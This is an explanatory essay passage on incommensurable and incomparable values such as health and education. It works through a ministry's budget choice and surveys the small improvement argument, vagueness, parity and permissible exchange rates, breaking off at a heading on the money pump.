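# Comparing Health, Education and Other Goods That Share No Common Measure, in Welfare Statistics and in AI Decisions

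## The problem, the basic concepts and a running example

Two goods are incommensurable when they share no common unit, so that nobody can say by how much one outweighs the other. Health and education, for example, both make lives better, and statisticians can count both, but a year of healthy life and a year of school are not amounts of the same thing. Philosophers have discussed such goods since Aristotle, and they are also a practical problem for anyone who has to divide a budget, compile an index of national well-being or give an AI system more than one objective.

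Take a ministry with one budget and two programmes that it could fund. The clinic programme, H, would add 1,000 healthy life-years to the population. The school programme, E, would add 2,500 school-years. The money covers only one of them. To compare the two, the ministry needs an exchange rate, the amount of one good that counts as worth one unit of the other. Let a school-year be worth r healthy life-years. Then E is worth 2,500r life-years, and E is better than H exactly when r exceeds 0.4. A slightly better clinic programme, H+, would add 1,010 life-years, and E beats it only when r exceeds 0.404. (Philosophers use slight improvements like H+ to test whether two options are really equal in value, in what they call the small improvement argument.)

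The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to say whether r has a correct value and, if it has none, how the ministry should choose one. Giving What We Can's *Apples and oranges* (2014), a blog post from an organisation that recommends charities, raises this question in practice. It asks how much extra education in the developing world is worth a year of healthy life, and warns that the difficulty of answering does not justify an arbitrary choice. Some official statistics already contain an answer, including the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations combines health, schooling and income.

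### Rankings, scales and utility

An ordinal scale records only order, such as first, second and third. A cardinal scale also records the distances between items. A cardinal scale with an arbitrary zero is called an interval scale. Fahrenheit is an example, so 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. A ratio scale, such as length on a yardstick, has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one object twice as long as another. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) uses these distinctions in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* to define two values as incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both.

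Health and education each have a ratio scale, life-years for one and school-years for the other. H+ adds 1 per cent more life-years than H, and E adds 2,500 times as many school-years as a programme that keeps one child in class for one more year. But counting the years does not measure their value, since a child's tenth year of school may be worth less than the first.

A better-than ordering ranks options by value. Decision theorists usually require it to satisfy two axioms, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if H+ is at least as good as H, and H is at least as good as E, then H+ is at least as good as E.

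Completeness is the more doubtful of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example close to the ministry's case, which is whether a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The answer depends on what a preference is. Many economists treat preferences as dispositions to choose. On that view completeness is automatically satisfied, because the ministry will end up spending the money on something. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. An official can fund the schools without judging them better, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in having no judgement about some pairs of options. Richard Jeffrey proposed a middle position, accepted by most decision theorists, that a ranking may have gaps provided one could fill them without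 violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an official judges E at least as good as H+, and H at least as good as E, but H+ better than H. Starting with H+, the official will swap it for E, swap E for H, and then pay to get H+ back, ending up with H+ again but less money. Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity can still fail, because different features may matter in different comparisons. John Broome answers that transitivity is part of what "better" means.

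A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive. Any two real numbers can be compared, so anyone who assigns real-valued utilities has made every outcome comparable with every other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out. If the ministry has no ranking of H against E, no single utility function represents its view.

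Suppose the ministry does have one, and sets r at 0.5. It ranks the options, from worst to best, as doing nothing, H, H+ and E. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 record this order, and so do 0, 10, 11 and 12. Now suppose the school programme is risky, with an even chance of working fully and an even chance of adding nothing. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The risky programme's expected value is 1.5 on the first set of numbers, above H's 1, but 6 on the second set, below H's 10. Ordinal numbers therefore cannot settle choices under risk, and the ministry needs cardinal utility to make them.

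John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive cardinal utility from preferences between lotteries. To apply their method, we ask the ministry for the lowest chance of E, with nothing as the alternative, that it would accept in place of H for certain. If it answers 80 per cent, H scores 0.8 on a scale where nothing scores 0 and E scores 1. If the ministry also values every extra year of a given good equally, its exchange rate r follows from 0.8 × 2,500r = 1,000, which gives r = 0.5.

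The method gives health and schooling a common unit only if the ministry can already compare clinics with schools, because it must name an exact probability at which it is indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume this ability to compare in their completeness axiom; they don't derive it. The resulting scale is also specific to whoever answered the question. Two officials who give identical answers may still care about the outcomes to very different degrees.

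Some comparisons need no exchange rate. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on one. H+ dominates H whatever the value of r, because it adds ten more life-years without reducing schooling. Neither H nor E dominates the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no available option dominates. It contains H+ and E if all three programmes are available, and H and E if the improved clinics are not. Dominance also applies under risk, so a school programme that would turn out better than E in every possible state of the world is the better choice, whatever the probabilities. The ministry can use dominance to rule out inferior options, but it must still choose among those that remain.

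### Measuring and ranking

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans found that if a square has sides of length 1, no ratio of whole numbers equals the length of its diagonal, which is the square root of 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) uses the case to distinguish ranking from measuring, because the Greeks could rank the two lengths but, without irrational numbers, could not say exactly how much longer the diagonal was. Modern mathematics puts both lengths on the scale of real numbers, so, as Chang remarks, the original example was not a true case of incommensurability. Aristotle applied the word to values. He thought some goods were too different for any single unit, such as money, to measure them, though he hinted that a stipulated currency might do well enough for practical purposes. An r that the ministry stipulated would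 be such a currency.

Incomparability is a stronger claim. Two options are incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them, so neither is better, they are not equal, and they are not on a par. Parity is a fourth relation, proposed by Chang, between comparable options when neither is better and they are not equal. A relation is positive if it describes how the options stand to each other. "H is not better than E" does not describe a positive relation, because it leaves open whether H is worse, equal or something else.

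Incomparable options are always incommensurable, because a single scale that measured both would rank them. But options without a common unit may still have a ranking. Chang, in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, observes that one alternative can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units".

Easy cases confirm this. If E were a school programme that added three school-years in all, everyone would fund the clinics without first working out r, because only someone who thought a school-year worth more than 333 years of healthy life could disagree. Boot (2017) argues in *Problems of Incommensurability* that incommensurable values make options hard to compare only if neither value clearly ranks above the other and the options differ significantly on both. The choice between H and E meets both conditions.

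The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart worried about public policies of this sort, which contribute to the common good in such different ways that no scale seems able to show which contributes more. The economist Amartya Sen was less troubled. He argued that even if values have many dimensions, it may not be difficult to decide what to do once our weights on them are clear enough. That is true, but it doesn't help the ministry much, because it has no clear weight. Boot similarly replies that finding the right weights is the central problem.

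When neither option is better and they are not equally good, the ministry faces a hard choice, whatever the explanation. The literature is inconsistent about what to call such options. Joseph Raz calls them "incommensurable", and so does the latest version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, although its 2021 revision recommended keeping that word for goods without a shared cardinal scale.

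### Better in what respect?

A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it cannot simply be greater. Chang holds in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that, similarly, one thing can be better than another only with respect to something, which Chang calls the covering consideration. H is clearly better than E with respect to healthy life, and clearly worse with respect to schooling. The ministry has a problem only because it wants to know which programme is better with respect to something that includes both health and schooling, such as how well people's lives go.

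r therefore has no value until someone names the covering consideration. A school-year may be worth almost nothing in life-years if the consideration is the relief of present suffering, and a good deal if it is national income in thirty years. Two officials who quote different rates may be using different covering considerations.

Some philosophers think that values can be ranked in the abstract, without a covering consideration, so that human life is simply more important than a good meal. Chang replies with the example of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but stops after sixteen and sometimes goes out for a fine dinner. The doctor has not misjudged the worth of human life, because living a life as a whole requires a balance of values, and by that standard the dinner sometimes comes first.

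Specifying the covering consideration also makes it easier to notice when someone avoids a hard comparison by switching to a different consideration, which is common. Chang imagines the judge of a piano competition who cannot rank two finalists on musical talent and gives the prize to the one whose uncle is paying for the event. A minister who cannot rank H and E on well-being and picks the one that is easier to staff has made the same kind of switch.

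None of this requires the ministry to decide whether health in general outranks education in general. It is choosing between two particular programmes, and Chang argues that particular instances of two values may be comparable even if the values are incomparable in the abstract.

### How far the common measure fails

Philosophers have distinguished several ways in which values might lack a common measure, and not all of them make rational deliberation about conflicts between values seem impossible. *Value incommensurability* (Richardson 1994) describes the common view that rational deliberation can consist in maximising a measure if all values share it, but can seem impossible when values conflict and no such measure exists.

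James Griffin described two ways one value can outrank another. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. If health trumped education, one extra healthy day would outrank all the schooling in the country. Governments evidently do not believe this, since they run schools while treatable patients wait for care. Discontinuity is weaker, and means that enough of one good outranks any amount of the other. This has some appeal at the extremes, since keeping a population alive at all may matter more than any quantity of lessons. But H is a modest addition to the health that people already have.

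Neither idea rules out a common scale, as the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. Suppose the value of extra schooling levels off and never exceeds the value of 900 life-years. Then H outranks any amount of schooling, but every programme still has an exact score in life-years.

David Wiggins's version fits health and education much better. On his version, two values are incommensurable if there is no general way to trade them off across the whole range of situations. A year of school is worth more to a child who is well enough to learn, and more where there are jobs that require it. A rate for trading health against schooling that suits one district could therefore be badly wrong in another. Even without a general rate, there can still be a right answer for a particular district in a particular year.

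Richardson distinguishes strong commensurability, the thesis that one common value ranks the options in every conflict, from weak commensurability, the thesis that some value ranks them in each conflict, though it may be a different value each time. For health and education, the strong thesis looks false for the reasons just given, but the weak thesis is in dispute. If the weak thesis holds for the ministry, then H or E is the right choice, or they are exactly equal, even though no formula gives the answer. If it fails, the ministry may face a hard choice that further thought about r would not resolve.

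### What will happen and what it is worth

Judging a programme involves two tasks, which Giving What We Can describes as tracing the programme's effects and then comparing their value. An argument about one task is easily mistaken for an argument about the other. When a person in Malawi avoids malaria, the effects include less suffering, less worry for the family, a less crowded hospital and more income from work, some of which may pay for the children's schooling.

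Better tracing of effects can change the ministry's problem a great deal. If healthy children attend school more often, the clinics might add 300 school-years as well as 1,000 life-years. The ministry would then compare 1,000 + 300r with 2,500r, and E would be better only if r exceeded about 0.45. If the clinics added 2,500 school-years, H would dominate E and the ministry could choose without knowing r. Unless one option dominates, facts about effects change the threshold but don't show whether r is above or below it.

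Expected value calculations use separate numbers for the two tasks. The statistician Leonard Savage built this separation into decision theory in 1954. In his theory, beliefs are about states of the world, such as whether enough teachers turn up, and desires are about outcomes, such as years of schooling. Two officials might both reject the school programme for different reasons. One gives it an 80 per cent chance of working, with nothing gained if it fails, and sets r at 0.45. The other is certain that it will work and sets r at 0.36. Both value it at 900 life-years and choose the clinics, but better evidence on teacher attendance could change the first official's mind and not the second's. Savage proved that one can work out a person's probabilities and utilities separately from a rich enough set of preferences. His proof also assumes completeness, so it does not cover an official who has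 no settled ranking of clinics against schools.

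## Hard choices and the competing explanations of them

Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either in law or as a clarinettist, and to whom neither career seems better. To test whether the two careers are equally good, he supposed that the legal career improves slightly. If they had been exactly equal, the improved legal career would now be better than the musical one. But it does not seem better, and the choice is as difficult as before, so the careers were not equal.

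This is the small improvement argument. Call the options A and B, and let A+ be a slightly improved version of A. The argument has three premises:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If all three premises are true, A and B cannot be equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. By the first premise, neither A nor B is better than the other, so the choice between them is a hard choice.

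The ministry's programmes fit this pattern, with H as A, E as B and H+ as A+. Suppose officials have studied H and E and judge neither better. H+ dominates H, so it is certainly better than H. If H and E were equally good, a school-year would be worth exactly 0.4 healthy life-years, and H+ would be better than E, with 1,010 life-years against the equivalent of 1,000. But officials who cannot rank H against E probably cannot rank H+ against E either. Their difficulty was in deciding how much schooling is worth, and ten more life-years do not help with that.

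The argument began in work on preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. In the 1980s Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong turned it into an argument about value and moral requirements. Chang (2002) gave it its present name in *The Possibility of Parity*. The conclusion is more troubling when it is about value, because an official with no preference between H and E may simply be undecided, but if neither programme is better and they are not equal, further thought will not reveal a better one.

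Nobody disputes the second premise. Epistemicists, who think that choices are hard only because of our ignorance, hold that one of the other two is false. If the true value of r is anything but 0.4, then H or E is better and the first premise is false. If it is exactly 0.4, then H+ is better than E and the third premise is false. Philosophers who appeal to vagueness hold that "better" is too imprecise for the first and third premises to be true together. Any precise meaning of "better" would set a value for r, and every value makes at least one of those premises false.

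Incomparabilists accept all three premises and conclude that A and B are incomparable. Believers in parity also accept the premises but reject the conclusion. The conclusion depends on a further assumption that if two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis.

### Ignorance

An epistemicist holds that r has a true value, perhaps 0.47, which the officials do not know. Donald Regan defended a view of this kind, that of any two sufficiently well-specified things, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Forrester (2022) as a more recent defender.

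Since the example fixes what the programmes will do, the missing knowledge must be about how much a year of school is really worth. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) makes a similar point about a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces in the Second World War and staying at home with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would still have been hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field agree and that epistemicism is a minority position, but does not argue against epistemicism.

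One of Chang's examples is a choice between a cup of coffee with a sharp, pungent taste and a cup of tea with a soothing, fragrant one. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be ignorant of, because you have tasted both drinks and are the authority on which tastes better to you.

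The officials have no such authority over the value of schooling. They are more like the university committee in another of Chang's examples, which must decide which of two philosophers has shown more talent. The committee reads everything, takes advice from around the world, argues at length and concludes that neither has shown more. Chang thinks the members have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that an epistemicist must explain why careful people so often make the same mistake. An epistemicist could answer that people who cannot find a winner tend to conclude that there isn't one. Chang replies that the committee has more to go on than that, but its members might find it hard to tell evidence that there is no winner from a failure to find one. The coffee and tea example is therefore better evidence, since it shows that some choices are hard without ignorance, but it leaves open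 whether the ministry's choice is one of them.

Chang also has a version of the argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. She supposes that, for some very different careers, one extra dollar of salary can never turn the worse career into the better one. By adjusting the first career's salary a dollar at a time, we can reach a version that is neither better nor worse than the second career. If the two were equal, adding fifty cents would make the first career better and removing fifty cents would make it worse. A single dollar could then turn the worse career into the better one, which contradicts the supposition. So the two are not equal.

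The reasoning is valid, but an epistemicist will reject its starting premise. If r is exactly 0.4, then a clinic programme that adds half a day less than 1,000 life-years is worse than E, and one that adds half a day more is better. It is surprising that a single day could change which programme is better, but anyone who believes r has a true value has already accepted this.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) offer a newer argument for complete comparability, based on language. They argue that if two things have any height at all, one is at least as tall as the other, and that all comparatives in natural languages, including "better", work this way. On their view, we may still not know which of two things is better, or it may be vague. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, reply with an imaginary society in which people "stand higher than"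 their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Two cousins then do not have equal standing, but neither stands higher than the other, and none of this is vague. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow that existing languages may contain no such comparative. If so, they are content to use "better" as a technical term.

### Vagueness

"Better" may be vague in the way that "bald" is. For some men, there is no fact of the matter about whether they are bald, even if we count their hairs. On a common theory of vagueness, a vague word has a range of acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. For the ministry, each acceptable value of r gives a sharpening of "better". It is true that either one programme is better or they are equal, because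 this holds for every value of r. But "H is better" may be true for some acceptable values and false for others, in which case it is neither true nor false.

John Broome, the best-known defender of this view, sets out the problem in what he calls a standard configuration. One option stays fixed, here the school programme E, and is compared with a range of others, here clinic programmes that add anywhere from one life-year to 10,000. E is better than the clinic programmes at the low end of the range and worse than those at the high end. Between them there may be a zone where neither E nor the clinic programme is better. If the zone contains only one clinic programme, that programme is exactly as good as E.

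The indeterminacy in a wider zone could be hard or soft. If it is hard, it is false that the clinics are better and false that E is better. If it is soft, each claim is neither true nor false, meaning the zone consists of borderline cases. Raz thought that value could be softly indeterminate, but that there were also genuine cases of hard indeterminacy. Broome argues that all the indeterminacy is soft.

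Broome's original argument relied on what he named the collapsing principle. On this principle, if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose there is a hard zone from about 600 to about 1,400 life-years, with blurred edges, and a clinic programme with 1,450 life-years lies on the upper edge. It is false that E is better than this programme, and unclear whether this programme is better than E. Under the collapsing principle, this asymmetry is enough to make the programme better than E, which means it was not on a blurred edge. The same reasoning applies to every programme on either edge, so a hard zone could not have blurred edges. Since "better" is clearly vague, Broome concluded that there are no hard zones.

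The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. Elson imagines caring only about whether a holiday destination is a large country, so that all large countries are equally good and all others are equally good but worse. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France might be better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

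In a chapter of the 2022 essay collection *Value incommensurability*, Broome accepts that the counterexample shows the principle is not true in general. He points out that Elson's preference is contrived and that the example contains no hard zone. The counterexample does not refute a weaker principle, on which x is either better than y or equally good, and this principle would still exclude hard zones. Broome declines to use it because he sees no reason to accept it once the original has failed.

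The case for vagueness now rests mainly on two other arguments. The first is parsimony. Everyone accepts that evaluative words are vague, and Andersson and Elson argue that if vagueness can explain hard choices, we don't need incomparability or new value relations. The second is Broome's observation that hard choices seem to come in degrees. If two clinic programmes in the middle zone add 700 and 1,300 life-years, the second surely comes closer to being better than E. If the zone is soft, we can explain why, because the second programme is better than E on more of the sharpenings. If the zone is hard, both programmes are definitely neither better nor worse than E, and there seems to be no respect in which one comes closer.

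Parsimony favours vagueness only if vagueness explains hard choices, and Chang denies in the same collection that it does. When it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and nothing is left to settle. But if the minister decrees that r is 0.5, which makes E better, officials can still sensibly ask whether the schools really are the better programme. Chang calls this open question a resolutional remainder. Defenders of vagueness have suggested that this remainder is only unease, which we feel because so much is at stake or because we know that equally competent people would have decided differently. Chang answers with the example of a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings by pupils. Hardly anything is at stake, yet an arbitrary decision that one is more beautiful does not settle whether it is.

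This shows that high stakes are not the explanation, but it does not refute the vagueness view. Defenders of that view can say that the minister's decree gave "better" a new and more precise meaning, and that the officials are still asking their question in the old sense, in which it has no answer. Calling the question vague also does not make it trivial. Broome insists that a zone of vagueness can be wide and that what we do within it can matter a great deal.

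The small improvement argument cannot show which side is right. Officials who say that neither programme is better may mean only that neither is definitely better, as we would expect if "better" were vague. Chang concedes this point to Klocksiem and accepts that the case against vagueness needs a separate argument.

### Incomparability

Raz drew the most direct conclusion from the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, which is that neither career is better, the two are not equal, and nothing more can be said about how they compare. On this view, the ministry's officials have not overlooked a fact about r, and their difficulty does not come from a vague word.

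Raz had a further reason to expect incomparability, at least among some goods. Many people would be indignant if they were offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this indignation reflects a belief that companionship and money are not exchangeable, and that people must hold this belief to have such a relationship. In his view, someone who would name a price is incapable of that kind of companionship, though they are not making an error about value. Chang objects that incomparability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

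Whatever its merits for marriage, this argument has little force for clinics and schools. Governments move money between the two every year, and no valuable relationship depends on their refusing to. An argument from regret would not help either. If the ministry funds the clinics, some children will miss years of school that no clinic can give them. But as Griffin pointed out, a loss can be irreplaceable even when the choice was easy, as when a person who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream goes without chocolate.

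The incomparabilist must also explain why some comparisons between health and schooling are easy. A programme that adds three school-years is clearly worse than H, so the two goods are not too different to compare. On the incomparabilist's view, incomparability must begin at some point as the school programme grows, and end once the programme is large enough. The best-known argument for parity starts from this difficulty.

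### Parity and rough equality

Chang argues that parity, the fourth relation she proposes, is different from incomparability. She imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who calls two things incomparable whenever neither is better. That person has missed that two things can also be equally good. Chang thinks that people who recognise only these three relations may have missed parity in the same way. When two options are on a par, they differ in value, as they do when one is better, but the difference does not favour either option.

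The case for parity rests on what Chang calls the chaining argument. It compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
3. A series of imaginary sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the one before by a small amount in a single respect.
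4. So small a difference cannot make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, Mozart is comparable with the next.
5. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.
6. Since Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but not in any of the three usual ways, there must be a fourth way.

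The same steps would apply to the ministry's choice. A clinic programme that adds one life-year is clearly worse than E. Adding more life-years, one at a time, eventually turns that programme into H. If adding a single life-year can never make a programme that is comparable with E incomparable with it, then H and E are comparable.

Boot, Andersson (in *Parity and Comparability*, 2016) and other philosophers have criticised this argument. Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth step, which resembles the key step in the sorites fallacy. An example of that fallacy is the argument that someone with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Each step seems plausible only because "rich" has no sharp boundary. Chang saw this problem and argued at length that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative"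 or "equally creative".

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this defence protects the argument against only one kind of vagueness. Even if Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, the word "comparable" may itself be vague. Some sculptors near the bottom of the series would then be definitely comparable with Mozart, others further up would definitely not be, and there would be no precise point at which comparability ends. The fourth step would be false but would seem just as compelling as it does now, as in the argument about the rich man.

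Chang suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because things are not more or less comparable, but admits that this may not be decisive. Elson argues that it would not help Chang's case anyway. An opponent who believes in a sharp boundary thinks that at some point a small difference does make two artists incomparable. The fourth step contradicts this, so anyone who could prove that step would already have refuted the opponent without needing the chain. Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, but seems right that the chaining argument gives an incomparabilist no new reason to believe in it.

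Chang also limits the fourth step to goods that can be balanced against each other, because it fails for goods that cannot. Suppose dominance were the only way to compare clinics with schools. A school programme that added nothing would be worse than H, since H would be better on health and no worse on schooling. Adding one school-year would make the two incomparable, because H would no longer dominate. The ministry's goods are not like this, because everyone would still choose H over a programme that added one school-year. But an incomparabilist can accept that we are able to balance health against schooling in lopsided cases and deny that we can in closer ones. The limit therefore does not show that the argument applies to H and E.

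Other philosophers had already proposed something that sounds like parity. Parfit described two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. Neither the novelist nor the first poet is worse than the other. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but not better than the novelist. Parfit called the novelist and the first poet roughly equal, and Griffin used the same term. Options can be roughly equal in this sense even when they differ greatly and the choice between them is important. H and E could be roughly equal even though thousands of lives would go differently depending on which was chosen.

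On Chang's interpretation, Parfit keeps the three familiar relations but allows each to be either precise or rough, so one option can be precisely or roughly better than another. Parity, by contrast, is a new relation, not a loose form of equality. Writers usually invoke rough equality when the options share the quality in question, such as literary merit, and parity when they have very different qualities, as a composer and a sculptor do. H and E are more like the composer and the sculptor.

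Griffin's rough equality is close to the vagueness view, since he attributed apparent incomparability to vagueness. Parfit, who later spoke of "imprecise equality", denied that the imprecision came from vague concepts or lack of knowledge. It is unclear how, if at all, imprecise equality differs from parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Parfit's notion elusive, and Wlodek Rabinowicz defines the two in the same way.

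### Permissible exchange rates

Rabinowicz's definition belongs to a more general account, which he and Alan Hájek developed into a model of hard choices. They define value by what it is fitting to prefer, so one option is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two options are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. Often there are several reasonable ways to weigh the considerations, and each produces its own permissible ranking. If some rankings put A first and others put B first, neither option is better and they are not equal. A choice is hard when it is permissible to prefer either option.

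Suppose a reasonable judge could set r at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6, and none of these is uniquely correct. These four values are the ministry's permissible weights. H is worth 1,000 life-years and H+ is worth 1,010 at all four, while the value of E depends on r.

| Exchange rate r | Value of E in life-years | Better of H and E | Better of H+ and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | H | H+ |
| 0.3 | 750 | H | H+ |
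| 0.5 | 1,250 | E | E |
| 0.6 | 1,500 | E | E |

The verdicts on H and E split two against two, so the choice is hard. H+ is better than H because it is better at every rate, yet the verdicts on H+ and E split the same way. All three premises of the small improvement argument are therefore true. The extra ten life-years don't change the split because they are few compared with the gap of 1,000 life-years between the lowest and highest permissible values of E. A clinic programme would have to add more than 1,500 life-years to be better than E, and fewer than 500 to be worse.

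The test can also mislead if the improvement is too large. If the permissible rates ran only from 0.399 to 0.401, E would be worth between 997.5 and 1,002.5 life-years. The choice between H and E would still be hard, but H+, with ten more life-years than H, would be better than E. An official who saw this might wrongly conclude that H and E were equal. An improvement of one life-year would show that they were not.

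Hájek and Rabinowicz use the model to define how close one option is to being better than another. A clinic programme with 700 life-years beats E at one of the four rates, and a programme with 1,300 beats it at three, so the second is closer to being better than E. Broome thought only vagueness could easily explain this gradation. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" if it wins on nearly all the permissible rankings, and they allow more reasonable rankings to count for more.

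Moving repeatedly to an option that is "almost better" than the last can end in something worse than the starting point. Suppose there are four options and three permissible rankings, which from best to worst are 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Two of the three rankings place option 2 above option 1, two place 3 above 2, and two place 4 above 3, so most rankings favour each step. But all three place 1 above 4. With 101 options and 100 rankings of the same pattern, each step is an improvement according to 99 of the rankings, but the last option is below the first on all 100.

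This cannot happen to the ministry as long as its rankings differ only in a constant value of r. Of any two programmes that trade health against schooling, one ranks higher at every r below some level and the other at every r above it. A programme that ranks higher at three of the four values must therefore rank higher at both middle values, 0.3 and 0.5. If each programme in a series ranks above the one before it in this way, the last ranks above the first at those two values, so it cannot be worse.

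The danger arises when rankings contain thresholds. Officials might agree, for example, that no gain in health makes up for schooling so short that children never learn to read, but disagree about how short that is. Hájek and Rabinowicz discuss a different case, Parfit's argument that small apparent improvements can take us from a population with excellent lives to a vast one with lives barely worth living. They suggest that some of the steps are only almost improvements. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider the idea of degrees an advance, but argue that it avoids Parfit's conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks.

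The ministry cannot use the model to find out which rates are permissible. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that they start from the value judgements they accept and work backwards to the weights on rankings that fit them. The model also doesn't settle which explanation of hard choices is correct. A defender of vagueness can use the same table and treat the four rates as sharpenings, or precise meanings, of "better". On that view, it is true that one of H and E is better, because each rate ranks one above the other, but it is not settled which. For Hájek and Rabinowicz, it is false that either is better, because the rates rank H and E differently. They prefer their own account because they think reasonable people may weigh things differently, but they grant that they have not refuted the alternative. The boundary of the permissible set may itself be vague, in which case both accounts are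 partly right.

Rabinowicz counts options as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that parity is incompatible with giving each option an interval of values instead of a single value.

### What the explanation changes for a ranking

Suppose an official has to rank H, H+ and E for a published report. If the problem is ignorance, a complete ranking exists and the official should estimate it. The natural method is to treat the four rates as hypotheses about the true r. If they are equally likely, the expected value of E is the average of 500, 750, 1,250 and 1,500, which is 1,000 life-years. An epistemicist who reasons this way ranks H and E equally, and H+ above E because it provides ten more life-years. On the permissible-weights model, those ten life-years do not determine how H+ and E rank.

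The result of this calculation depends on the choice to measure everything in life-years. Measured in school-years, H is worth 5,000, 3,333, 2,000 or 1,667, depending on r. The average is 3,000, against 2,500 for E, so H wins outright. An official who is unsure of r therefore has to decide which good to use as the unit before taking an average, and the probabilities don't determine that choice.

The other explanations all leave a gap in the ranking. H+ is above H, but E has no settled place relative to either. If vagueness causes the gap, the official may fill it by adopting one sharpening, as long as they use it throughout. Ranking H above E at a rate of 0.3 and E above H+ at a rate of 0.5 would imply that H is better than H+, which is false at every rate.

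If the gap is due to incomparability or parity, any rate the official adopts to close it reflects a decision rather than a fact about which programme is better. The published list would look the same in both cases. But on Chang's view a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, so a minister can justify funding either programme if H and E are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

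## Choosing rationally without a complete ranking

Amartya Sen sets a lower standard for a justified choice than Chang does. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), he argues that we can stop reasoning once we find an option that no other option beats, even if it is not the best.

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no available option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but when a ranking has gaps, a maximal option may not be optimal. If the ministry cannot rank H against E, neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, so on Sen's view the ministry may reasonably fund either.

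Sen calls a ranking with gaps a partial ordering, and it can still rule out many options. Doing nothing is not maximal, since both programmes are better. If H+ is available, H is no longer maximal. In Sen's example, a man called Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may be unable to rank the two, however carefully he reasons. He would still have good reason to let Nineveh be destroyed if the alternative were the destruction of the whole of Syria.

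Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks, unable to choose. Sen prefers to suppose that one haystack was probably better and the ass could not work out which, though many tellers assume that it was indifferent. Either haystack was better than starving, so the ass had a good reason to eat without first finding the better one. The ministry would make the same mistake if it let its budget lapse while it studied r. In an earlier paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen used the term "decisional inescapability" to mean that we may have to choose before we have finished judging.

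The small improvement argument is therefore less of a threat to rational choice than it first appears. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) suggests that such arguments cause trouble only if the ranking is complete. An official who insists on completeness has to treat "neither is better" as "they are equal", which the argument rules out.

Maximality can also admit too many options. Suppose the ministry could run a split programme that adds 450 life-years and 1,125 school-years, 45 per cent of what each full programme would achieve. The split programme is better than E at the permissible rates of 0.2 and 0.3, and better than H at 0.5 and 0.6. It is maximal because neither full programme is better than it at every rate, even though at each rate one of them is. It fails a stricter test proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, which requires an option to come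 first on at least one permissible ranking.

### The money pump

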